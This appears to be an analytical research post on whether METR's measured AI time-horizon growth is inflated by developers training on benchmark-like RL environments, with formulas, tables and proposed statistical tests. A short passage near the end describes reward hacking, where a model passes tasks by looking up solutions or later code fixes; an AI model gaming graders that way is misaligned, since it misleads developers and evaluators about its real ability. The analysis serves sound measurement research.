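Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents, with rewards for the final outcome, might explain the faster growth since 2024. They said this training could have given a one-time boost from the easiest gains, in which case growth would slow when those ran out. But they thought it more likely that agency training would raise the growth rate above that of 2019 to 2024, because reinforcement learning after pretraining (the initial training on text) might use compute more efficiently than pretraining does as tasks get longer.

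ryan_greenblatt leaned the other way in August 2025, after GPT-5 came out. Greatly expanded reinforcement learning could have brought horizons of eight hours by then, the post argues, and they were nowhere near that. The 135-day doubling time for 2025 seemed consistent with a single bump at o3's release, followed by growth close to the historical rate. The post also raises the possibility of diminishing returns, if developers kept adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained model that hardly improved. It forecasts a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, a little faster than history and much slower than the recent fits.

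METR's figures at the time supported this. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released 113 days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. That is a doubling time of about 204 days, almost exactly the long-run rate.

Other forum commenters reached a similar view by looking at compute. Spending on reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with spending on pretraining. They argued that if the acceleration ended when that spending caught up, it would have moved the old trend forward by about a year at most. With a seven-month doubling time, a year is 1.7 doublings, which would make time horizons about 3.3 times as long.

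*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", gives the most detailed version of this argument. It estimates that time horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post suggests that this pace depended on how fast companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, and that they could probably keep that up for not much more than another year. Its best guess is a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain of 3.4 doublings, or two years of progress at the slower pace.

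The two estimates of the head start differ partly because METR changed its suite in between. By the step formula, a head start of only about two doublings, or about 14 months, is enough to explain the 109-day doubling time of models since 2024 on the original suite. Explaining the 89-day doubling time on the larger suite takes three doublings, or almost two years. If the larger suite is the better measure, a one-year boost explains only part of the acceleration.

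*METR Time Horizons* also checked whether METR's choice of coding tasks could explain the speedup, and found that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, had also started rising about twice as fast in early 2024. That makes a quirk of METR's suite a less likely explanation. Training towards benchmarks could still explain the speedup, because developers can target the other benchmarks in the index too.

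Several commenters under the post thought the one-time pattern was clearer in the 80% horizons. One described a plateau after GPT-4, rapid improvement while reinforcement learning scaled up, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3, on a higher line. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6 fell on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%, while its 50% horizon was causing great excitement. The post's author wanted more data before calling it a trend, since the 50% plot had no such slowdown. That caution was sensible, because METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 showed that failures on very short tasks had almost halved its 80% horizon, so part of the apparent return to the old slope came from the fitting method.

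### The expected slowdown in 2026

Growth did not slow when expected. The evidence for a boost at o3 weakened first, because it depended on a gap of about half a doubling between the time horizons of o3 and GPT-5. When METR measured both models on its larger suite, it got 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, which shortened the doubling time between them from 204 days to 137.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. From o3 to that model, horizons doubled roughly every 115 days, or every 137 days with the 9-hour horizon that METR obtained after removing failures on short tasks. Both rates are faster than the 170-day doubling that ryan_greenblatt had expected and much faster than the historical rate. Each is calculated from only two points, and the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide, so they can't establish a new slope. They are evidence,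 though, against growth having already returned to normal by the summer of 2025.

Forecasters at METR were surprised as well. Cotra calculated that if the 2019 to 2025 pace continued from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, which already looked much too low by March.

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still saw no evidence that exponential growth was slowing, but its suite had reached its measurement limit and could no longer have detected a slowdown among the strongest models.

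Kinniment and colleagues restored some of that ability with new tasks introduced in November 2026. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the pace that *METR Time Horizons* had predicted would slow during the year. They also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, because the new tasks are harder, and switching to a harder test also causes a one-time shift, in this case downwards. Joining the two sets of results into one line would mix that shift with the real growth and suggest that horizons had taken about eight months to double.

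Other evidence also points to faster progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The one-time account treats that earlier period as unusually fast, so if it had been right about the timing, progress should have slowed after October 2025.

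This evidence covers a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, which is a different cause from the first adoption of reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning may have started to run out in 2026, as predicted, while automated research more than made up for the decline. The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far, but reinforcement learning could still have given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025.

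In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) allows that AI labour contributed to the recent speed-up, but thinks some of it came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, without any increase in research effort. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should attribute more of it to easier progress, since progress did get faster. Because progress can stop being so easy, a sceptic about automated research has more reason to expect a later slowdown, though not at any particular date.

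Epoch AI found signs of both a one-time jump and faster growth. In April 2026 it compared eight kinds of curve on METR's horizons, its own index and a set of mathematics benchmarks, judging each by how well it predicted later models. The best used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, whereas a purely one-time boost would have made the two lines parallel. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

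If the gap is constant, horizons on work outside the benchmarks should also grow as fast as they do on METR's plot, only from a lower level. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, and if it were constant it wouldn't affect the slope. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

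Real research work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides unfamiliarity, so Naam's ratios overstate any targeting gap. Naam also inferred the METR-style horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so they aren't direct measurements by METR. The divergence is still hard to reconcile with a constant gap, and it contrasts with Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that performance on messy and clean tasks had improved at similar rates until May 2025.

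## Targeting that intensifies with each generation: an inflated growth rate

A gap that widens with each generation of models would produce the kind of divergence Naam found. The faster the gap widens, the more it inflates the measured growth rate.

### Adding the gap to the slope

Let D again be the underlying doubling time in months, and u₀ the base-2 logarithm of the underlying horizon at the start. Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows by g doublings a month. Then

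$$\log_2(\text{measured horizon}) = u_0 + \frac{t}{D} + g\,t$$

The measured horizon rises by 1/D + g doublings a month, so

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{D} + g$$

For example, suppose the underlying doubling time is seven months, a new generation comes out every six months, and each generation adds half a doubling to the gap. Then g is 0.5/6, or 0.083 doublings a month. The underlying rate is 1/7, or 0.143, so the measured rate is 0.226 doublings a month, which gives a measured doubling time of about 4.4 months.

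| Month | Underlying horizon | Gap (doublings) | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 0 | 1 h |
| 6 | 1 h 49 min | 0.5 | 2 h 34 min |
| 12 | 3 h 17 min | 1 | 6 h 34 min |
| 18 | 5 h 57 min | 1.5 | 16 h 49 min |
| 24 | 10 h 46 min | 2 | 43 h 4 min |

The measured and underlying horizons both form straight lines on a logarithmic plot, so the measured trend looks as regular as the underlying one. With a single step, the fitted slope drifts back towards the true one as data accumulate. Here, each new model falls exactly on the inflated trend line, so more data make the wrong slope look more certain.

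### Correcting a measured doubling time

Anyone who has an estimate of g can run the formula backwards:

$$D = \frac{D_{\text{measured}}}{1 - g\,D_{\text{measured}}}$$

The product g × D_measured is the share of the measured growth that comes from the widening gap. In the example it is 0.083 × 4.4, or 0.37, and dividing 4.4 by the remaining 0.63 gives the underlying doubling time of seven months. If the product reached 1, the underlying horizon wouldn't be growing.

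Applied to METR's two recent doubling times, the 89 days of January 2026 and the 3.6 months of November, the correction gives these underlying doubling times:

| Growth of the gap (doublings a year) | Measured: 89 days (2.9 months) | Measured: 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

An error in g matters more when g is larger. In the last column, raising g from 0 to 0.5 doublings a year adds about 0.6 months to the answer, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds 2.5.

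If targeting explained the whole acceleration from a 207-day doubling time to an 89-day one, the gap between measured and underlying horizons would have had to grow by 0.195 doublings a month, or 2.3 a year. After two years it would be 4.7 doublings, a factor of about 26, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to an underlying horizon of 28 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 is big enough, but it overstates the targeting gap. A 26-fold gap on comparable software tasks would be hard to miss, so targeting probably explains at most part of the acceleration.

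### Why the gap might grow steadily

A gap that grows in a perfectly straight line sounds contrived, but it follows from two ordinary assumptions. One is that returns to spending are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on benchmark-like environments adds the same amount, k doublings, to the gap. The other is that this spending grows exponentially, doubling every d months. If S is spending at month t and S₀ is spending at the start, then

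$$\text{gap} = k \log_2\!\left(\frac{S}{S_0}\right) = k\,\frac{t}{d}, \qquad g = \frac{k}{d}$$

With k at 0.5 and spending that quadruples every year (so d is six months), g is 0.083, the value in the example above.

Logarithmic returns are plausible because practice tasks overlap. The first thousand debugging environments probably cover the most common ways an agent fails, and many of the next thousand cover the same ones. But this is an assumption, and k could well change as models improve.

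The way developers choose tasks also helps the gap grow as models improve. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories about the business. Training compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time. One said that a developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones. The practice tasks therefore get harder as the models improve, without anyone deciding to target a benchmark.

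Developers also buy copies of websites for training agents once and reuse them for later models, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Each generation can therefore train on the accumulated copies as well as any new ones.

Some data purchases may target benchmarks directly. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on data suppliers from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), relays claims that some buyers pay for question sets to climb leaderboards. It also says model developers now calculate the return on their data purchases and blacklist suppliers whose data are a mess. If they judge that return by benchmark scores, their purchases will drift towards benchmark-like tasks even if nobody intends it.

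At least one public example shows how much a batch of training tasks can raise a model's score. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, had specialists write 1,928 tasks and used them to train an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) recounts that the model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, which would lengthen a time horizon by about 1.1 doublings if the steepness β were 0.86, as in the earlier worked example.

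Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of $200 to $2,000 a task, so the tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, plus the computing. The result comes from a company that sells such tasks, and β on this benchmark could be quite different. The Qwen model also started from a low score, and a leading model that has already had a lot of similar training would presumably gain less. Testing on a separate set of tasks doesn't settle how far the gain transfers, because the two sets could contain very similar kinds of tasks.

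### What developers spend

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on environments, so the figures come from leaks, interviews and investors, and they conflict.

The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and expected such spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The figures may differ partly because the larger one includes work that Anthropic does itself or buys from other kinds of supplier.

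ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of one year's training data at $500 million and reports that OpenAI expected this cost to fall.

Suppliers' revenue has grown much faster than the ForkLog figures imply. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Revenue rose 22-fold in 2025 and about fourfold in the next ten months.

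Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the market. Some of Mercor's growth may have come from customers who left its rival Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of Scale, SiliconANGLE reported in September 2025. Mercor's revenue also includes expert work other than building environments.

These estimates imply quite different trends. Suppose again that k is 0.5 and the underlying doubling time is seven months. An eightfold rise in spending over five years, as in the OpenAI plan, widens the gap by 0.3 doublings a year and shortens the measured doubling time only to about 6.0 months. Growth at Mercor's 2026 pace widens the gap by about 1.2 doublings a year and shortens the measured doubling time to about 4.1 months.

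It's also unclear how much of the spending goes to tasks that resemble METR's. Kourabi and Patel describe coding environments as the most in demand, but Barber and Denain found that growth was shifting towards office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Practice on a copy of a spreadsheet program presumably does little to improve performance on METR's machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

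Even a small share could matter, though, because METR's January suite has only 228 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per practice task, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and five million. If only 1% of 500,000 resembled METR's, there would be more than 20 practice tasks for every task in the suite.

Some tasks cost far less than that, because programs can extract them from existing code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that extracted 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

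Spending can grow faster than the number of tasks, because developers may also pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should pay more. They estimated that a developer would soon use about $480 of computing to train on one task once, from 64 attempts of half a million tokens (the units of text that models process) at $15 per million. Using the task five times would bring that to $2,400, which they thought made little sense to spend on a $100 task. The three work for Mechanize, a company that sells expensive tasks, and they used the price that customers pay for tokens, which is higher than a developer's own cost. Still, Barber and Denain's interviewees report task prices in a similar range.

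Better tasks could also slow the growth of the gap. Erdil and colleagues say that mass-produced tasks are less varied, and varied practice seems more likely to teach skills that carry over. A developer that spent money on the quality of its tasks might therefore see more real improvement and a smaller gap than one that spent the same amount on quantity.

### A gap that accelerates, stops or meets a ceiling

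Steady growth is only one possibility. The table below shows the measured doubling time, in months, over successive half-years. In every case, the underlying doubling time is seven months and the horizon starts at one hour.

| What happens to the gap | Months 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | Gap at month 24 (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.5 each half-year | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
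| Grows by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, then 1 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Grows by 0.5 twice, then stops | 4.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Grows by 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, then 0.06 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Grows by 0.5, but tasks stop at 8 hours | 4.4 | 4.4 | 21 | no growth | –0.4 |

If the gap grows at an accelerating rate, the trend line bends upwards. This could happen if spending grew faster than exponentially, or if models became good at building environments for their successors. AI systems speeding up AI research could produce the same bend, so someone looking only at the plot might mistake that for the cause.

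When the gap stops growing, the measured doubling time returns to seven months, but the line stays one doubling higher than it would have been, as it does after a one-time boost. This slowdown would be easy to see, and people could mistake it for slower AI progress, although the underlying horizon grew at the same rate throughout.

Spending on environments can't grow faster than developers' budgets for long. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026 and around $65 billion, about twice as much, in 2027. Suppose environments take 5% of a budget that doubles every year, and spending on them quadruples every year. Their share would be 10% after one year, 20% after two and 40% after three. Around then, growth in spending on environments would have to slow to the growth rate of the whole budget. With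 k at 0.5, the gap would then grow by half a doubling a year instead of one, and the measured doubling time would lengthen from 4.4 months to 5.4.

If spending stopped growing, the gap could still widen for a while as reusable environments accumulated, but with logarithmic returns it would widen more and more slowly, as in the fourth row. A developer that buys the same number of environments every year doubles its stock between the first year and the second, then needs two more years to double it again.

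In the last row, the benchmark has no tasks longer than eight hours, so the measured horizon can't rise above that. (Real benchmarks become unreliable near the top instead of stopping at an exact limit.) The underlying horizon keeps growing and is 10 hours 46 minutes by month 24, so the benchmark understates the model's horizon. With targeted training, the measured horizon reaches eight hours after 13 months instead of 21.

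Models often reach a benchmark's ceiling. In a podcast in which Epoch AI staff discussed whether benchmarks are doomed, the host said that most last only months. Tom Adamczewski is building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models recreate existing programs without seeing their source code. He said that models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Evaluators respond by adding harder tasks, so a trend line across several versions of a benchmark can include several periods in which the gap grew and then shrank.

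### General ability, or skills bought one at a time

The arithmetic assumes that the gap widens. People disagree about whether the extra growth reflects a gap at all, and much of the disagreement is about how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others.

Models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums uncorrelated with it. The main component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it amounts to a general score.

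The next component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models with high values do well on agent tasks and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". The pattern matches the common view that Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents.

The post offers two explanations for the general score. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to improve separately. Scores rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in them all. The benchmark data look much the same in both worlds.

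In a fully deep world, practice on METR-like tasks improves performance on unfamiliar tasks just as much, so g is zero however much developers spend. In a fully contingent world, it doesn't improve performance on unfamiliar tasks at all, so all the growth that comes from targeted environments widens the gap.

The post leans slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic's models were excellent at agentic coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment, which suggests a limit to how far skills carry over. The post treats developers' spending on specialised environments as stronger evidence, but concedes that they might spend this money even if the training generalised very well.

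The overall correlation between benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure one general ability. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 17 benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a wide span of release dates agree even if the abilities behind them are separate. Epoch AI makes this caveat itself, using the example of METR's time horizon, which covers models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in this dataset.

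In a contingent world, progress on benchmarks needn't slow down, since developers can keep paying to train new skills as long as they have the money. The post expects broad improvement to continue as long as growth and investment do, with little extra help from generalisation. The underlying horizon would describe only the shrinking set of tasks that nobody had yet paid to train for.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

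Ryan Greenblatt, who forecast in August 2025 that growth would be only a little faster than the historical rate, doubts that RL environments should be treated as a special case. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, responds to people who expected capabilities to jump once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones.

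Greenblatt replies that the existing trend already reflects improving environments. A long, straight trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without a steady supply of them, progress would have slowed. On this view, better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and further improvement is needed to stay on the trend.

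One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the gains were still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other work that was nearly as valuable, and that companies have always shifted resources in this way. Greenblatt also expects AI systems' help with building environments to increase gradually, and sees no reason for a sudden threshold at which they take over the work.

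The faster growth since then counts against Greenblatt's forecast, but it doesn't show that environments caused the difference, since AI-driven research could also explain it.

Greenblatt's argument is about the measured trend and leaves open how much of that trend is underlying ability, so a gap between the two can widen while the measured trend stays straight and on its historical course. Suppose a developer's general progress adds 0.14 doublings a month, and the developer then moves some staff and computing to benchmark-like environments. General progress falls to 0.10, the environments add 0.04 to the measured slope, and half of that 0.04 transfers to general ability. The measured slope is still 0.14, or a doubling every 7.1 months, as Greenblatt's argument predicts. But the underlying slope has fallen to 0.12, or a doubling every 8.3 months, and the gap grows by about a quarter of a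 doubling a year.

### Growth that transfers

The split between gains that transfer and gains that don't applies to growth rates too. Let a be the slope that comes from everything else, e the slope that environments add on the benchmark, and τ the share of e that transfers. Then

$$\text{measured slope} = a + e, \qquad \text{underlying slope} = a + \tau e, \qquad g = (1-\tau)\,e$$

Take a measured doubling time of four months, which is 0.25 doublings a month, and suppose environments supply 0.15 of it:

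| Share that transfers (τ) | Underlying slope | Underlying doubling time | Growth of the gap per year (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 4.0 months | 0 |
| 60% | 0.19 | 5.3 months | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.145 | 6.9 months | 1.3 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 10 months | 1.8 |

If all of the gain transfers, as in the top row, subtracting the whole contribution of environments would give a doubling time of 10 months, which is two and a half times the correct value.

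How well skills transfer probably differs between kinds of environment and changes over time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the founder of an environment company, said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities. Another founder described coding environments moving from simple bug fixes to the tools that programmers use at work, such as issue trackers and code editors. That change should help skills carry over to real jobs.

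Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. A model might pass a task by looking up the solution, or by finding the fix in a later version of the same code. If training rewards this often enough, the model may learn habits that raise its scores only on automatically graded tests. Stricter graders remove some of that false progress, so a developer that improved its environments every year could make the gap grow more slowly.

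Greenblatt also expects better methods of making training data to carry over to models several years later less well than other algorithmic progress does. If so, part of the growth is genuine, but the developer has to keep paying for new environments to sustain it.

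## Tests that could tell the two cases apart

To correct a measured doubling time, you need an estimate of g, the rate at which the targeting gap grows. You can't get one from the METR plot, because its slope is the sum of g and the underlying growth rate. For example, a measured doubling time of four months fits an underlying horizon that doubles every four months with a constant gap, every six months with a gap that grows by one doubling a year, or every 12 months with a gap that grows by two doublings a year. All three produce the same straight line, so adding more models to the plot wouldn't tell them apart.

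A bend in the line doesn't distinguish the two cases, since either part of the sum can bend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows that different explanations can fit the same points. It splits METR's horizons into a contribution from base models and another from reasoning training, each following an S-curve. On this account, growth from base models began to slow soon after September 2024, growth from reasoning would slow in the near future, and horizons would then level off. METR's exponential covers the same history but has no plateau. Horizons kept rising through 2026, which is evidence against an early plateau, but that evidence had to come from new models.

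Measuring the gap for a single model doesn't help much either, because both cases involve a gap. Suppose the measured horizon doubles with each of three generations:

| Generation | Measured horizon | Underlying horizon if the gap is constant | Underlying horizon if the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | 2 h (gap 1.0) | 2 h 50 min (gap 0.5) |
| 2 | 8 h | 4 h (gap 1.0) | 4 h (gap 1.0) |
| 3 | 16 h | 8 h (gap 1.0) | 5 h 39 min (gap 1.5) |

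Testing only the second generation would not tell the two cases apart, because both have a benchmark horizon of eight hours and an underlying horizon of four. The underlying horizon doubles every generation with the constant gap, but every two generations with the growing gap.

### Measuring the gap in every generation

The decisive test is therefore to run several generations of models on two suites: a targeted suite of the kinds of tasks that developers train on, and an untargeted suite of comparable tasks that nobody has trained towards. The next step is to plot each generation's gap, the number of doublings between its horizons on the two suites, against release date.

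A straight line fitted through the gaps has a slope b, in doublings per generation. Dividing b by the months between generations gives g. Gaps of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 mean METR's growth rate is right but its level is too high, while gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 mean the growth rate is inflated too. METR's comparison of its public and private tasks is a rough version of this design.

The untargeted suite is hard to keep untargeted, because developers may start training on similar tasks at any time. The safest approach is to write the tasks after the newest model has finished training, then run every model generation on them at the same time.

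That requires access to the old models, which developers often withdraw. When METR moved to its larger suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. If evaluators can't count on later access, they have to test each model on a private suite when it comes out and keep the results. Anyone can store a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but the gaps for these models may differ from those of the leading closed models.

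Writing new untargeted tasks for each generation of models would keep the tasks unfamiliar, but it would introduce a new error each time, because one batch might be harder than the next. Running all the models on the same tasks avoids this.

The choice of tasks can also make the gap appear to grow when it doesn't. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. If evaluators pick untargeted tasks because the newest model fails them, they leave out tasks that this model would have passed and older models would have failed. This makes the newest model's untargeted horizon look too short and its gap too wide.

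### Which errors cancel

Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single horizon because a task sample that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. Likewise, if the untargeted suite happens to be hard for AI, every model's gap is too large by about the same amount, and b doesn't change.

Differences in how human work is timed can make such an error large. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If contractors had timed one suite and maintainers the other, every gap would be off by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which is more than most estimates of the whole targeting effect. The growth of the gap would still be correct if the ratio was the same for short and long tasks, so it's easier to measure how fast the gap grows than how big it is.

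Errors that affect one model on both suites also cancel, because the gap is the difference between that model's two horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and had changed earlier models' horizons less. The mistake had made METR's trend line too steep. In a comparison of two suites with similar task lengths, it would have largely cancelled, because it would have inflated both horizons of each recent model.

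Difficulty also needs to rise with human time in a similar way on both suites. On METR's suite, it is roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the untargeted suite had no such flat stretch, a model with a horizon in that range could gain several doublings on METR's suite and half a doubling on the other, and the gap would jump without any targeted training. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time with any set of horizons, and comparing the two suites' plots would reveal the mismatch.

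### How many generations it takes

The remaining error is specific to one model on one suite. According to METR's January note, a horizon's error bars have typically been a factor of about 2 in each direction. These are 95% intervals, so the standard error is about half a doubling. The gap combines two of these errors, one from each suite, but the part shared by all models cancels. If the shared part is half of the variance (a guess), the gap for each generation has a standard error of about 0.5 doublings.

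For n evenly spaced generations, each with an error of σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

With five generations, the number under the root is 10, so the standard error is 0.5/3.16, or about 0.16 doublings per generation. If the gap really grows by 0.25 doublings per generation, that is 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With seven generations, it is about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

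| Generations | Standard error of b | Growth of 0.25, in standard errors | Chance of detecting growth of 0.25 | Chance of detecting growth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 11% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 35% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 75% | over 99% |
| 9 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 97% | over 99% |

At one generation every six months, five generations take two years and seven take three. The percentages apply when evaluators know the size of the error in advance. If they have to estimate it from the same few points, their chances are lower.

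A test with five generations would probably be enough to detect a gap that grows by half a doubling per generation. With that growth, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to an underlying one of 5.1 months. The test would usually miss a gap growing half as fast, but that matters less because the underlying doubling time would be only 4.2 months. Finding no growth would still be useful. The 95% range would allow the gap to grow by about 0.6 doublings a year, so the underlying doubling time could be as long as 4.4 months but probably not much longer.

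Adding tasks would improve precision without a longer wait. Four times as many tasks in each suite would roughly halve the error, and growth of 0.25 would then be 3.2 standard errors from zero after five generations. More runs per task would add little, since a model usually passes or fails the same task every time. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of timed human work for their original 170 tasks, so four times as many would take about 10,000 hours for each suite.

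Evaluators could also test models from several developers in each generation. With three developers and independent errors, growth of 0.25 would be 2.7 standard errors from zero after five generations. This result would be an average, though, so it could hide the fact that one developer's gap grew quickly while the other two developers' gaps didn't.

### Looking for a break in the line

Testing the existing trend line for a break takes much less work. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, uses a common version called a Chow scan. For each release date with at least three models on each side, the paper fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then calculates how much better the two lines fit than a single line. It places the break at the date with the biggest improvement. Because the scan picks the best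 of many dates, the paper uses resampled data to check how often chance alone would produce an improvement as large.

On one measure, the scan located a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and a break that strong would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. On another measure, the best date was the same, but an equally strong break would occur by chance 12% of the time, so the researchers kept a single trend line.

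METR's plot has few data points for such a scan. The larger suite had 11 record-setting models in January 2026, which leaves six possible break dates if each side needs three models. A slope estimated from three models is very uncertain, as the table above shows for the gap.

False alarms are another weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and tried a break test on simulated data. The test usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that growth had accelerated by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. On real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast.

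A clear break in the trend would not identify its cause. METR thought AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's recent speed-up but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Better pretraining or a widening gap between benchmark scores and real capability could also steepen the trend. If that gap has grown steadily since the first model on the plot, there would be no break.

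The scan is most useful for recognising a finished one-time boost, because the line should jump and then return to its old slope. If the line stays steeper, the underlying growth rate may have risen or the gap may be widening.

### Replacing the suite

Each time evaluators replace a suite, they create a natural experiment. If the new tasks are unfamiliar, the gap resets to zero, and models that had benefited from targeted training should get shorter horizons on the new suite. Every model since the boost should drop by the same amount if the boost was one-time, while newer models should drop more if the gap was growing.

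When METR replaced its suite in January 2026, the newer models rose and the oldest ones fell:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | –0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | –1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
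| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

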